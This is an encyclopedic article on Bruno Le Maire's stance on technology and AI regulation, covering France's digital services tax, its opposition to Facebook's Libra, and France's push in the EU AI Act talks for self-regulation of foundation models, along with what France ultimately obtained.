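# Bruno Le Maire on AI regulation and European AI sovereignty

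## Who is Bruno Le Maire, and how did he see technology and power before 2023?

Bruno Le Maire (born 1969) is a French politician and writer who was economy and finance minister under President Emmanuel Macron from May 2017 to September 2024. From 2023 he argued that Europe should build its own artificial intelligence before regulating it, and his ministry led France's opposition to binding rules on the most general AI models.

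Those rules belong to the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The original draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and put duties on others it classed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models, are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses, like the model behind a chatbot. They fit the draft's scheme badly because their makers cannot know in advance whether a customer will use them to rank job applicants or to write recipes. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers had to decide whether to put duties directly on the makers of these models. This was the part of the law that Le Maire's ministry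 fought over.

### Career and powers

Le Maire studied French literature at the École normale supérieure and the Sorbonne, and then attended the École nationale d'administration (ENA), the school that trained France's senior civil servants. He joined the foreign ministry in 1998 and soon began working for Dominique de Villepin, the future prime minister, becoming his chief of staff in 2006. He won a seat in the National Assembly in 2007, took charge of European affairs in December 2008, and was agriculture minister from 2009 to 2012. He tried twice to lead the French right, losing the party leadership to Nicolas Sarkozy in 2014 with just under 30% of the vote and taking 2.4% in the 2016 presidential primary. Six months after the primary, he joined Macron's first government, and he stayed at the economy ministry for more than seven years. He has since worked for the Dutch chip-equipment maker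 ASML and returned to government for one day in October 2025.

The ministry, usually called Bercy after its Paris location, prepares France's tax and budget bills, holds much of the money for industrial policy and screens foreign purchases of sensitive French companies. From 2022 Le Maire's title also included "industrial and digital sovereignty". Jean-Noël Barrot, a junior minister for digital affairs, worked under him on digital legislation until early 2024. The president set France's policy on Europe and represented the country among the EU's heads of government.

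Much of what Le Maire wanted, though, depended on EU institutions and other member states. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the member states and the European Parliament amend and adopt them. The Commission also runs trade policy and decides whether large mergers can go ahead. In February 2019 it blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which Le Maire had backed for months. He had a vote on EU tax proposals as a finance minister, but any one government can block them.

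### The "new empire"

Le Maire set out his view of Europe's place in the world in *Le nouvel empire*, a 112-page essay that Gallimard published on 4 April 2019, seven weeks before the European elections. Gallimard's description opens with a warning that Europe can disappear, meaning the political project and not the single market.

Le Maire had already used the image the autumn before. In *Europe must become a "peaceful empire", says Minister*, Le Maire (2018) told a Franco-German business audience that Europe had to assert itself between an American and a Chinese empire. He took the phrase "peaceful empire" from Alexis de Tocqueville. By an empire he meant a power that defends its borders, pursues its interests, has its own culture, and can tell its allies (the United States) from its rivals (China). He did not mean conquest or a federal state. In *Book Review*, de Vries (2019) explains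 that Le Maire wanted to build European sovereignty over time on top of the national sovereignties, and that he presented his readers with a choice between empire and archipelago.

De Vries, a former Dutch state secretary, found the case sensible and well written but familiar. He thought that each proposal followed French policy as Macron had already set it out, and that Le Maire left the idea of empire to the last pages and dealt with it hastily. The book was also a campaign document by a loyal minister, so it may not reflect only his personal convictions.

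Technology is part of the book's programme, but according to de Vries a common budget for the euro area is more urgent. Public support for industrial champions, looser competition rules and action against tax avoidance by global technology companies come later. Le Maire gave technology more weight in his speeches. In *The Future of Europe in the Context of Sino-American Competition*, a lecture for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri six days after the book's publication, Le Maire (2019) called technological sovereignty the "number one priority" for the coming years. The term means Europe's ability to build and control the technologies it depends on, without relying on the United States or China.

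His example in the lecture was the car. A future car would consist of a body, a battery and an autonomous navigation system, and Europeans would go on making elegant bodies. But if the battery came from Asia and the navigation system from America or China, Europe would have given away two-thirds of the industry's value. He concluded that a state that cannot make such things cannot really decide for itself, and that no European state can make them alone. In his view, nationalists who refused to pool European efforts were therefore handing artificial intelligence "to Shenzhen, to China or to the United States".

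Le Maire was already thinking about AI in 2018, mostly as a Chinese achievement. He told the business forum that a single Chinese communications company had opened an AI research centre in Shenzhen with 15,000 researchers, and that China was combining civilian and military AI while Europeans slept. He saw a danger in others owning the technology, but mentioned no dangers from the technology itself in either speech.

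Le Maire thought Europe had produced no Google or Amazon mainly because its companies lacked funding. He put venture capital in 2018 at €100 billion in the United States, €80 billion in China and €20 billion in Europe, though these figures are rough, since he said the American one included mergers and acquisitions. He called for a capital markets union, which would merge Europe's national markets for shares, bonds and venture capital so that companies could raise larger sums. The only regulations he blamed were the competition rules and some national burdens on banks. The French state's own contribution was modest by comparison. The innovation fund he promoted in 2018 held €10 billion, but by his own figures it would yield only €2.5 to €3 billion over ten years, or at most €300 million a year.

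The other half of Le Maire's programme was to protect European technology. He admired the American committee that vets foreign investments and wanted Europe to have "technological borders" too. He saw no sense in spending taxpayers' money on inventions that other powers could then buy, as a Chinese company had bought the German robot maker Kuka. His outlook is darker in his 2026 memoir, *Le temps d'une décision*. According to the review *When might replaces right* (2026), he no longer thinks that the old nations and the multilateral institutions make the decisions that count.

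### The digital services tax

Le Maire began pushing to tax American technology companies early in his time as minister. In August 2017, after a report that Airbnb had paid less than €100,000 of tax in France the year before, he called on EU countries to act together. The Commission proposed a European tax in 2018, but several governments preferred to wait for a worldwide deal at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that negotiates international tax rules. That November, Le Maire proposed a compromise in which the EU would adopt its tax at once and give the OECD two years to come up with something better. The compromise failed, and France went ahead alone. On 11 July 2019, its parliament passed what the French call the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

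An ordinary corporate tax falls on profit, and usually only where a company has a physical presence. A digital services tax falls on gross revenue, regardless of where the company has its offices, according to EconoFact's *The US*. The French rate is 3%. According to Fortune (2019), the tax covers revenue earned in France from targeted advertising and from running online marketplaces, and it applied retroactively from January 2019. A company pays only if its taxable digital services bring in more than €750 million a year worldwide and more than €25 million in France.

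A company with €5 billion of such revenue worldwide, including €400 million from France, passes both thresholds and owes 3% of the French amount, or €12 million. If its profit margin in France is 20%, it earns €80 million there, and the tax equals 15% of that profit. If the margin is only 5%, the profit is €20 million and the tax equals 60% of it. If the company loses money, it still owes €12 million. A purely French competitor with €600 million of revenue owes nothing, because it is below the worldwide threshold.

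That last case is the core of the American complaint. The Tax Foundation, a think tank in Washington, calls the tax discriminatory by design because it singles out industries that American companies dominate. The law does not mention nationality, and large European companies pay too. But Le Maire spoke openly of taxing "digital giants", and he said Europe had none.

A company that pays the tax can pass on the cost by raising its prices. Guyot (2026), in *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%*, reports that Google's advertising service and sellers on Amazon have passed on the French levy. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, therefore says that European sellers, app developers and advertisers bear the cost. The group has an interest in saying so, and it is unsettled how much of the total these businesses bear. If French shops and advertisers bear much of it, the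 tax affects the tech giants less than Le Maire promised.

Before the French vote, the first Trump administration opened an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs against trade practices it judges unfair. It then threatened tariffs on French goods but, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, postponed them while it investigated similar taxes elsewhere. In 2021 nearly 140 countries agreed in principle on new tax rules at the OECD. Most have moved ahead with one half of the deal, a 15% minimum tax on large companies. The other half, which would have given countries new rights to tax the largest multinationals and replaced the national digital taxes, has not taken effect. So the French tax, which Le Maire had presented as a stopgap, is still in force.

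The tax remained contentious after he left office. In October 2025 the National Assembly adopted an amendment to double the rate to 6% and raise the worldwide threshold to €2 billion, but the change never took effect (Cazeneuve, Cormier-Bouligeon and colleagues, 2025, *Amendement n° I-655*). A year later the Assembly's finance committee voted for 15%, which would have raised the yield from about €890 million to nearly €4 billion a year (Erculisse, 2026, *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %*). The company in the example would have owed €60 million. The full chamber rejected the increase at the end of October (Musset, 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*).

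In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax. Macron refused, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes ahead of G7* (2026). Eleven days later, Trump extended the threat to any European country that taxes digital services, according to Boursorama's *Trump menace les pays européens qui taxeraient les services numériques* (2026).

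The European tax that Le Maire failed to get in 2018, because it needed unanimous support, has come back. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, included a 3% levy in his proposal for the EU's next long-term budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*, gives the expected yield as €5.9 billion a year and notes that the levy would be added to the national taxes. The example company would then pay twice on its French revenue, €24 million in all. France supports the idea. Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, points out that the decision must again be unanimous, and that Ireland is firmly against the tax while the Netherlands and Sweden are reluctant.

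### Libra and the role of the state

In June 2019, while the tax was going through parliament, Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra. Users would have paid each other in a coin managed by an association of companies and backed by bank deposits and government debt in several currencies. Le Maire went further than he had with the tax, saying at the OECD on 12 September 2019 that France could not authorise Libra's development on European soil.

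His first reason was sovereignty. Issuing money is a power of states, and he did not want a private company with two billion users to share it. His second was systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through the whole financial system. Mediapart reported him saying that, with that many users, any breakdown in the currency or in the management of its reserves could cause "considerable financial disruption". He also feared that Facebook would abuse a dominant position. The next day the German finance minister, Olaf Scholz, joined him in rejecting the project, according to DW's *France, Germany reject Facebook's cryptocurrency plan* (2019).

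Le Maire did not object to the technology itself. Crowdfund Insider's *French Minister of Economy Says No to Libra* notes that he opened the speech by praising blockchain, the shared ledger on which Libra was to run. He also urged governments to work on a public digital currency of their own.

France never had to carry out its threat. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left the association in October 2019. The project shrank, changed its name to Diem, and sold its assets to the American bank Silvergate in January 2022. European opposition had made it harder for Libra to start, but the project ended because it failed to win over American regulators.

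In the same speech Le Maire stated his general view most plainly. The economics blog Econlib, which is hostile to him, quotes him as seeing no reason why new technologies should follow "a libertarian ideology that rejects all regulation" and denies the state any role. He already held this view in 2016, when he called Brexit a fabulous opportunity for France because the EU would lose its main champion of deregulation. At home he cut red tape and privatised, but he also taxed Google's revenue under threat of American tariffs and tried to keep Facebook's currency out of Europe. Although he was not enthusiastic about rules, he did not come to the AI Act with a general dislike of regulation.

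The tax and the ban both defended powers that a finance ministry regards as its own. Both were also aimed at American companies, so they do not show what he would do when the rules applied to European ones. When European rules blocked a European champion, as with Siemens and Alstom, he wanted them loosened.

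## Why did he say Europe should innovate before regulating AI?

In 2023 Le Maire extended his criticism of European rules from mergers to AI. On 13 September he said in Berlin that Europe had to end "excessive EU bureaucracy", according to Agence Europe's *Bruno Le Maire wants EU to reduce its regulatory burden*. On 5 October he told a conference of the public investment bank Bpifrance that France and Europe needed their own generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Calls for Increased Tech Innovation Investment* (2023) quotes him asking his audience to stop thinking about rules and controls all the time and "first think about innovating, investing and developing". He said Europe should not be "overtaken a second time by American or Chinese technologies".

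When he met the German and Italian economy ministers in Rome on 30 October, Le Maire said the United States had invested €50 billion in AI the year before, China €10 billion and the EU €5 billion, according to The Peninsula's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). On 2 November, at the end of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he repeated that innovation must come before regulation. He also wanted rules that would allow a "European OpenAI" to emerge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*.

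Le Maire gave the fullest version of this argument on 15 February 2024, at the opening of Google's AI hub in Paris, two months after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l’occasion de l’ouverture du Hub*, Le Maire (2024) said that Europe's habit was to regulate before innovating and that France would do the opposite. Regulating was fine, he said, but as a general rule "when you start by regulating an innovation, it's because you haven't mastered it". He preferred to innovate first and then put up all the necessary barriers.

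That spring he broadened his argument further. In Berlin on 19 March, he wanted the EU to pause its regulatory efforts, according to Denuit and Marchal's *Bruno Le Maire thinks EU should focus on innovation* (2024). In April he asked the European Commission for a law that would "remove pointless standards" from existing laws, Science|Business reports in *France, Germany, Italy call for single EU industrial strategy* (2024).

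Le Maire never laid out his argument in order, but his points form a coherent case. He argued that Europe lost internet services to American and Chinese companies and could lose AI the same way. In his view, a continent that starts with rules shows that it has not mastered the technology. He therefore thought Europe should build its own models first and write the rules afterwards.

### Mastery

Le Maire's remark about mastery fairly described Europe in 2023. Few European companies were building large models, and the EU was well ahead of the United States in writing a law for them. The policy implication is less clear. If Europe regulated because it had little AI industry to protect, dropping the rules would not by itself create one. China innovated and regulated at the same time. Its rules on generative AI services for the public took effect in August 2023, while its companies were still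 racing to release their first models.

The remark makes more sense if it is about knowledge. Officials who have never watched a company build such a model are likely to get the rules wrong, and a country with its own developers has people they can ask. But a government can also hire those people. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), a report by government-appointed experts, recommended that France build up its own capacity to evaluate AI systems.

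Le Maire had not always followed his own rule that Europe should innovate before regulating. In 2019 he refused to allow Facebook's digital currency, Libra, while it was still only a proposal and no European company had anything like it.

His main opponent on this point was the European commissioner Thierry Breton, who had also once been French finance minister. Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, compared AI to the car. People first discovered the freedom it gave them, then came the accidents, and then the road safety rules. Le Maire wanted the same order for AI, but Breton concluded that the EU should act quickly, because regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate. Some of Macron's deputies agreed with Breton. When Le Grip (2023), in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, presented the draft Act to a National Assembly committee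 that November, her party colleague Laurence Cristol said that without rules, start-ups would have no legal security and the public would not trust the new tools. According to the AI Now Institute's *To Innovate or to Regulate*, the European Commission has also argued that people must trust AI before it can spread through society.

A start-up gains less legal certainty than Breton promised, though, if it expects the Act to change within a few years. Le Grip supported the Act but asked for an early, fixed date for revising it, because she expected the technology to outpace the law.

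### The round Europe lost

Europe's loss of the internet is a reason to regulate later only if regulation caused it, and Le Maire mostly blamed a lack of money. In 2018 he said Europe had no Google of its own because it lacked funding, and at Google's hub he again named money as Europe's first weakness. The timing also suggests that regulation was not the main cause. The EU's best-known digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied only since May 2018, by which time Google, Amazon and Facebook had long dominated their markets. The directive it replaced dated from 1995 but was weaker.

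The French AI Commission shared his alarm, counting only ten European companies among the 100 most valuable technology companies at the end of 2023. It attributed France's weakness partly to risk aversion, too little public interest in the technology, and bureaucracy, which it thought harmed public research in particular. But it listed "belated regulation" alongside weak commitment to innovation among the mistakes of the past two decades. If that is right, delaying the rules again would repeat one of those mistakes.

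Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy of the far-right National Rally, expressed Le Maire's fear better than Le Maire did. He told Le Grip's committee that if Europe falls too far behind, it may have to use American and Chinese systems that work better and do not respect European rules, and so lose on both technology and regulation. The AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, but the EU's last resort against a company that ignores it is to keep its product out, which is hard when no European product can replace it.

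### When the rules would come

Le Maire promised barriers later, but he didn't say what would have to happen first. In the February speech he praised Mistral, a Paris start-up that was already releasing foundation models. Europe therefore already had a developer of its own, if that was what it needed before regulating.

Waiting also has drawbacks, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people and companies have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, a company that has not started training a model can easily meet a duty to document training data, but one that trained its model two years ago and kept no records may find it impossible. Waiting changes the politics too, because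 the state would then have to impose rules on companies it had helped to fund. Le Maire supported the proposed European champion in the case of Siemens and Alstom.

Le Maire made this case, oddly, as a guest of Google, one of the companies that had overtaken Europe the first time. Delaying the rules until European models are ready also delays them for Google's models. Le Maire gave a partial answer when he told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the United States was ahead but that he liked competition, and that the hub would bring talent to Paris. Arthur Mensch had started at Google before he co-founded Mistral, and Le Maire said he counted on getting Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google, back one day as well.

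This argument has some merit. Sabatou recalled that when a parliamentary inquiry asked a professor at the École normale supérieure about his AI students, the professor could not find one who had stayed in France. A Google job in Paris keeps such people in the country. But France gains a company only when they leave Google to start one, and until then Google owns what they make. In 2019, Le Maire used the example of the car to warn against this arrangement.

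### Risks and uncertainty

Le Maire acknowledged the risks of AI more than his slogan suggests. In the joint press release from Rome, reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, he accepted that the coming EU law should mitigate those risks. At Bletchley he asked for humility, saying that nobody really knew "what the risks on the longer term might be" and that states and companies should therefore work together on the "first pillars" of regulation.

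Taken literally, this contradicts his statement at the same summit that innovation should come first. The two statements are compatible if by "first pillars" he meant broad international principles and he objected only to detailed duties on developers in EU law, but he did not draw that distinction.

He told the press that governments should focus on short-term risks until the next summit. The news site csactu.fr reports that he named disinformation, the effect on jobs, and the concentration of the technology in a few private companies, which he called incompatible with the interests of citizens and states. This was also France's general position. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), France signed the summit's declaration but resisted the American and British focus on "frontier" risks, the gravest dangers from the most advanced models.

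Le Maire wanted to address the risk of concentration by having Europe develop its own AI, so on this point his industrial policy was also a safety policy. That policy does little about the other two risks, because a French model can write false news or do a translator's job as well as an American one.

Uncertainty about AI's risks can be a reason either to wait or to regulate early. Le Grip wanted any rules on foundation models to rest on proven risks, which would mean waiting until those risks were known. *AI regulation*, published by the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe a week after the summit, argued that Europe cannot wait to see whether AI does more good than harm before restraining it.

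Whether it is better to wait before regulating depends largely on what it costs to correct a mistake. Suppose an early rule would cost European companies €1 billion and prevent a harm that has a one in ten chance of happening. If the harm would cost €5 billion to repair, the expected cost of waiting is €500 million, so waiting is cheaper. If it would cost €50 billion to repair, with the same one in ten chance, the expected cost of waiting is €5 billion, so the early rule is cheaper.

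Market concentration looks hard to reverse. By Le Maire's own account, Europe had still not recovered from losing out on the internet. With concentration, one of the risks he took most seriously, waiting to regulate was therefore dangerous unless the rules themselves would keep European challengers out of the market. He believed they would, and most of his argument depends on that belief.

He also defended the British decision to invite China to the summit. Asked whether governments could work with Beijing given its human rights record, he replied that it depended on whether "you want to be efficient or not", and he called leaving China out a mistake. He thought the summit was the wrong place to discuss the human rights records of the countries that had signed its declaration. His tone had been different in October, when he described China as one of the two powers about to overtake Europe.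 There was some logic to including China, since Europe loses less by accepting rules that its rivals also accept, but the Bletchley declaration was not binding.

### Productivity and work

Although Le Maire had listed jobs among AI's risks at Bletchley, he mostly spoke of the technology as a way to make Europe more productive. In April 2024 he proposed a "European artificial intelligence community", modelled on the Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which countries would pool resources to raise productivity.

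He explained the link to jobs on 12 June 2025, when he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into what was holding back French industry. He was advising ASML by then, and declared it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2025), he said that people had feared robots would destroy jobs, but that robots had instead helped create them by raising productivity. France had 180 robots for every 10,000 employees and Germany had 300, and he made clear that German industry had done better. He said that France had missed out on robotics and would make no productivity gains unless it succeeded in AI.

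The comparison proves little by itself. In the same testimony he blamed France's industrial decline on production taxes seven times higher than Germany's, retirement at 60 and attacks on nuclear power, any of which could account for part of the gap. Robots and AI may also affect employment differently, because a factory that becomes more productive can win orders from foreign rivals and hire more people, while a town hall that answers letters with AI cannot.

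The French AI Commission was more guarded. In March 2024 it expected neither mass unemployment nor automatically faster growth. It estimated that automating some tasks could raise France's GDP by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years. That is 9% to 15% of France's 2023 GDP of about €2.8 trillion, or roughly one extra percentage point of growth a year. This boost to growth would end once the whole economy had adopted AI. Growth would rise permanently only if AI also sped up innovation, which the commission thought possible but uncertain. It expected some jobs to disappear and most to change, with a broadly favourable effect on employment. It also warned that France could miss the gains, as it had with earlier digital technologies. Between 2001 and 2022 wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and by 14% in France.

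Economists in Le Maire's ministry were also cautious. In *The Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Besson, Dozias and colleagues found it too early to see any effect on growth. But they found studies in which particular uses of AI made individual workers more productive, with the least productive workers gaining the most.

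## What did France seek in the EU AI Act, and what did it get?

France wanted the AI Act to leave foundation models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Instead, the Act puts binding duties on the makers of all such models and stricter ones on the makers of the most powerful. France's smaller gains were regular updates to the threshold between the two groups and a mention of trade secrets in the preamble.

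### From the tiered approach to the joint non-paper

The Commission's 2021 draft did not mention foundation models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for their developers. In an open letter in Le Monde, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) summarised what the Parliament wanted. Developers would manage the risks of their models, document them for the companies that build on them, and submit them to independent tests before release and regularly afterwards.

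The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states and the Commission in trilogues, the closed negotiations that settle most EU laws. By the autumn the likely compromise was a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. Spain, which negotiated for the member states, backed this approach, but France, Germany and Italy did not. On 10 November the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting over the deadlock, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act*. Time was short, since the next full trilogue was due on 6 December and the Parliament faced elections in June.

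On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper (an informal position paper) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in how people apply the technology, not in the technology itself. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

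The mandatory part was a model card, a data sheet that each developer would publish with the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), its intended uses and known limits, and the results of bias and security tests. A European body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, so a developer that published no card would have risked little more than bad publicity. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could create sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment. The paper did not specify how long the observation period would last.

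The three governments also rejected separate tiers for large and small developers. According to Euronews, they feared that customers would trust smaller European companies less if the code bound only the big American ones. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called their position a U-turn that made a tiered compromise less likely.

### Who spoke for France

The clearest record of Le Maire's own part comes from the Rome meeting on 30 October. He and his German and Italian counterparts, Robert Habeck and Adolfo Urso, welcomed the coming law but asked for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach". Meta.mk, citing the German news agency dpa, reports that all three warned against excessive regulation. In the press release that the Italian Embassy in Paris reproduced, however, Habeck raised general-purpose AI and wanted rules where specific risks arise in its application,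 while Le Maire's statement was mostly about investment.

The non-paper sets out the position of three governments and carries no minister's name, so it is not evidence of Le Maire's own wording, though it fits what he was saying that autumn. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reports that Barrot, his junior minister, had said in early June that he did not want to hold back European companies competing with the American giants. Macron made the non-paper's main point the day before it circulated. Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reports that he said in a video message to a start-up event in Paris that the law should regulate uses and not the technologies themselves.

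### The December deal and the February vote

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, said the final round lasted 37 hours. The deal included the binding rules for foundation models that the Parliament had insisted on. It also kept the two tiers opposed in the non-paper.

Macron criticized the deal three days later in Toulouse. He said Europe was far behind the Chinese and the Americans and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He wanted to revisit the rules if Europe lost its pioneers because of them. Le Maire does not seem to have reacted publicly to the deal at the time.

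While officials turned the deal into a legal text in January, France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opponents to win changes or reject the deal, according to Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for Euractiv. Under the Council's voting rules, a group of countries can normally block a law only if it has at least four members with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47%, but they needed a fourth country. Germany dropped out on 30 January, when its digital minister, Volker Wissing, who was isolated in his own coalition, gave way. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and did not want a quarrel while it chaired the G7. Belgium, which had taken over the negotiations from Spain, told the remaining sceptics to accept the text as it stood or reject it.

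The French government was divided too. Bertuzzi reports that the culture ministry opposed Bercy's critical line because it wanted to protect authors and other rightsholders. The interior ministry was satisfied with the deal's exceptions for law enforcement. Rejecting the whole text would have put both the protections for rightsholders and these exceptions at risk.

All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. France had been the last holdout, according to Insurance Journal's *France Now Backing EU AI Rules Ahead of Bloc Endorsement* (2024), and it attached "strict conditions" to its support. It wanted the EU to apply the Act without hampering competitive models, exposing trade secrets or overloading companies with paperwork. These conditions concerned how to carry out the law and did not change its text.

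### The final rules and the threshold

The final Act requires developers of all general-purpose AI models (its term for foundation models) to document their models, provide information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers that release a model openly, as Mistral did with its first models, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

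Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the systemic risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The usual estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). The six is there because, for each parameter and token, the computer needs about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

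| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Extra duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens. The model's purpose and number of users do not affect this calculation. However, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

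In December 2023 few models were above the threshold of 10^25 operations. The law professor Philipp Hacker, in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), counted GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others. The tiers France had opposed therefore protected Mistral at first, because the strictest duties fell on its American rivals. France's worry made more sense for the future. A typical 2024 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^25 operations take it roughly 7 million hours. At $2 an hour that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and the price was falling.

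### What France obtained

Bercy presented the outcome as a success, saying in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* that France's position had become favourable "because we have been heard". The ministry could point to regular updates of the threshold and to a recital on business secrecy, which future implementing rules would have to take into account. Recitals, which form part of an EU law's preamble, guide how courts and officials read the articles but create no rights by themselves.

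Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) described the same vote as a French retreat on two points. France had thought the threshold too low and the duty to disclose training content too broad. Open Future's reading fits the text better. The definition of a systemic-risk model did not change, and an update can lower the threshold as well as raise it. France failed to keep binding rules and sanctions off foundation models, the main purpose of the non-paper. It also offered to host the new AI Office, but the office became a department of the Commission.

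### The case against the French position

Members of the European Parliament objected that France would exempt the most powerful AI and leave compliance to the smaller companies using it. Bengio and colleagues said this was neither fair nor desirable, and was bad for European industry. Hacker argued that fixing a fault once at the source is cheaper than fixing it a thousand times downstream. If 1,000 companies used a model that gives dangerous medical advice, and each spent €20,000 finding and correcting the fault, they would together spend €20 million on something the developer might have fixed for €1 million.

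France replied that the risk depends on how a model is used. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C. He argued that governments ban malware, not the language it is written in. He has a point, since a hospital and a recipe site need different tests and the developer cannot run them all. But a C program does what its author wrote, while Bengio and colleagues pointed out that even the designers of a foundation model do not understand exactly how it works. Downstream companies would have learned about some faults from the model cards, but the cards would not have required anyone to fix them.

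Cost was the other main French concern. Cédric O, a former digital minister who was advising Mistral, argued that start-ups lacked the resources to comply, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Hacker cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. That is about €500,000 for a €50 million model. A company that can raise €50 million can afford this, though the estimate predates the detailed rules. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE still complained in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that the new requirements would take a lot of resources, on top of other recent EU laws.

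ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid binding rules. Macron in effect replied that he accepted regulation as long as it was "controlled, not punitive". Bengio and colleagues added that compliance would give European developers a label of trust and help them sell abroad. In their non-paper, France, Germany and Italy also thought that trust would win customers, but they expected a code without penalties to create it, whereas the researchers thought that only a binding law would.

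### Mistral's lobbying and Cédric O

At an event in Marseille that autumn, Breton said Mistral was lobbying for its private interests and contrasted it with Kyutai, a new non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. According to HyScaler, an unnamed lobbyist for a French technology company conceded that Mistral had private interests but replied that the public could use its models as freely as Kyutai's. That answer was fair in 2023 but became weaker in February 2024, when Mistral kept its new flagship model closed.

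According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Mistral had 22 employees, yet it met a senior Commission official about two months after its creation and joined a dinner with Macron at the Élysée. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, wrote after that dinner that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a policy based on it the next. The group's account traces the influence mainly to Macron and does not show that Mistral changed the mind of Le Maire, who had his own reasons to favour a European champion.

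Cédric O was the most controversial link between Mistral and the state. He was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. He also sat on the government's committee on generative AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, and his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. Fortune (2023) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, publicly told him that former officeholders should stay out of political activity on their old portfolio. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reports that French senators also criticised his role.

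His critics also accused him of changing sides. As a minister in 2022, O had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's rules then differed from America's. He answered under oath on 13 May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said his views had not changed. He said he had supported the original draft, which regulated uses of AI, and that the provisions he opposed entered the talks only in September 2023. His claim of consistency is plausible, because a person can want strict rules for uses and none for models. But the date he gave is too late, since the Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023.

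He told the inquiry that the threshold was no problem for a company as rich as Mistral but would burden small new ones with lawyers and paperwork. When asked which articles caused the trouble, he could not remember. He also said that developers above the threshold must seek authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission. Mensch had already called the final Act "perfectly manageable" in early 2024. Mistral's complaint was therefore mostly about the principle of regulating models and the costs that other companies might face.

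### The rules on models since 2025

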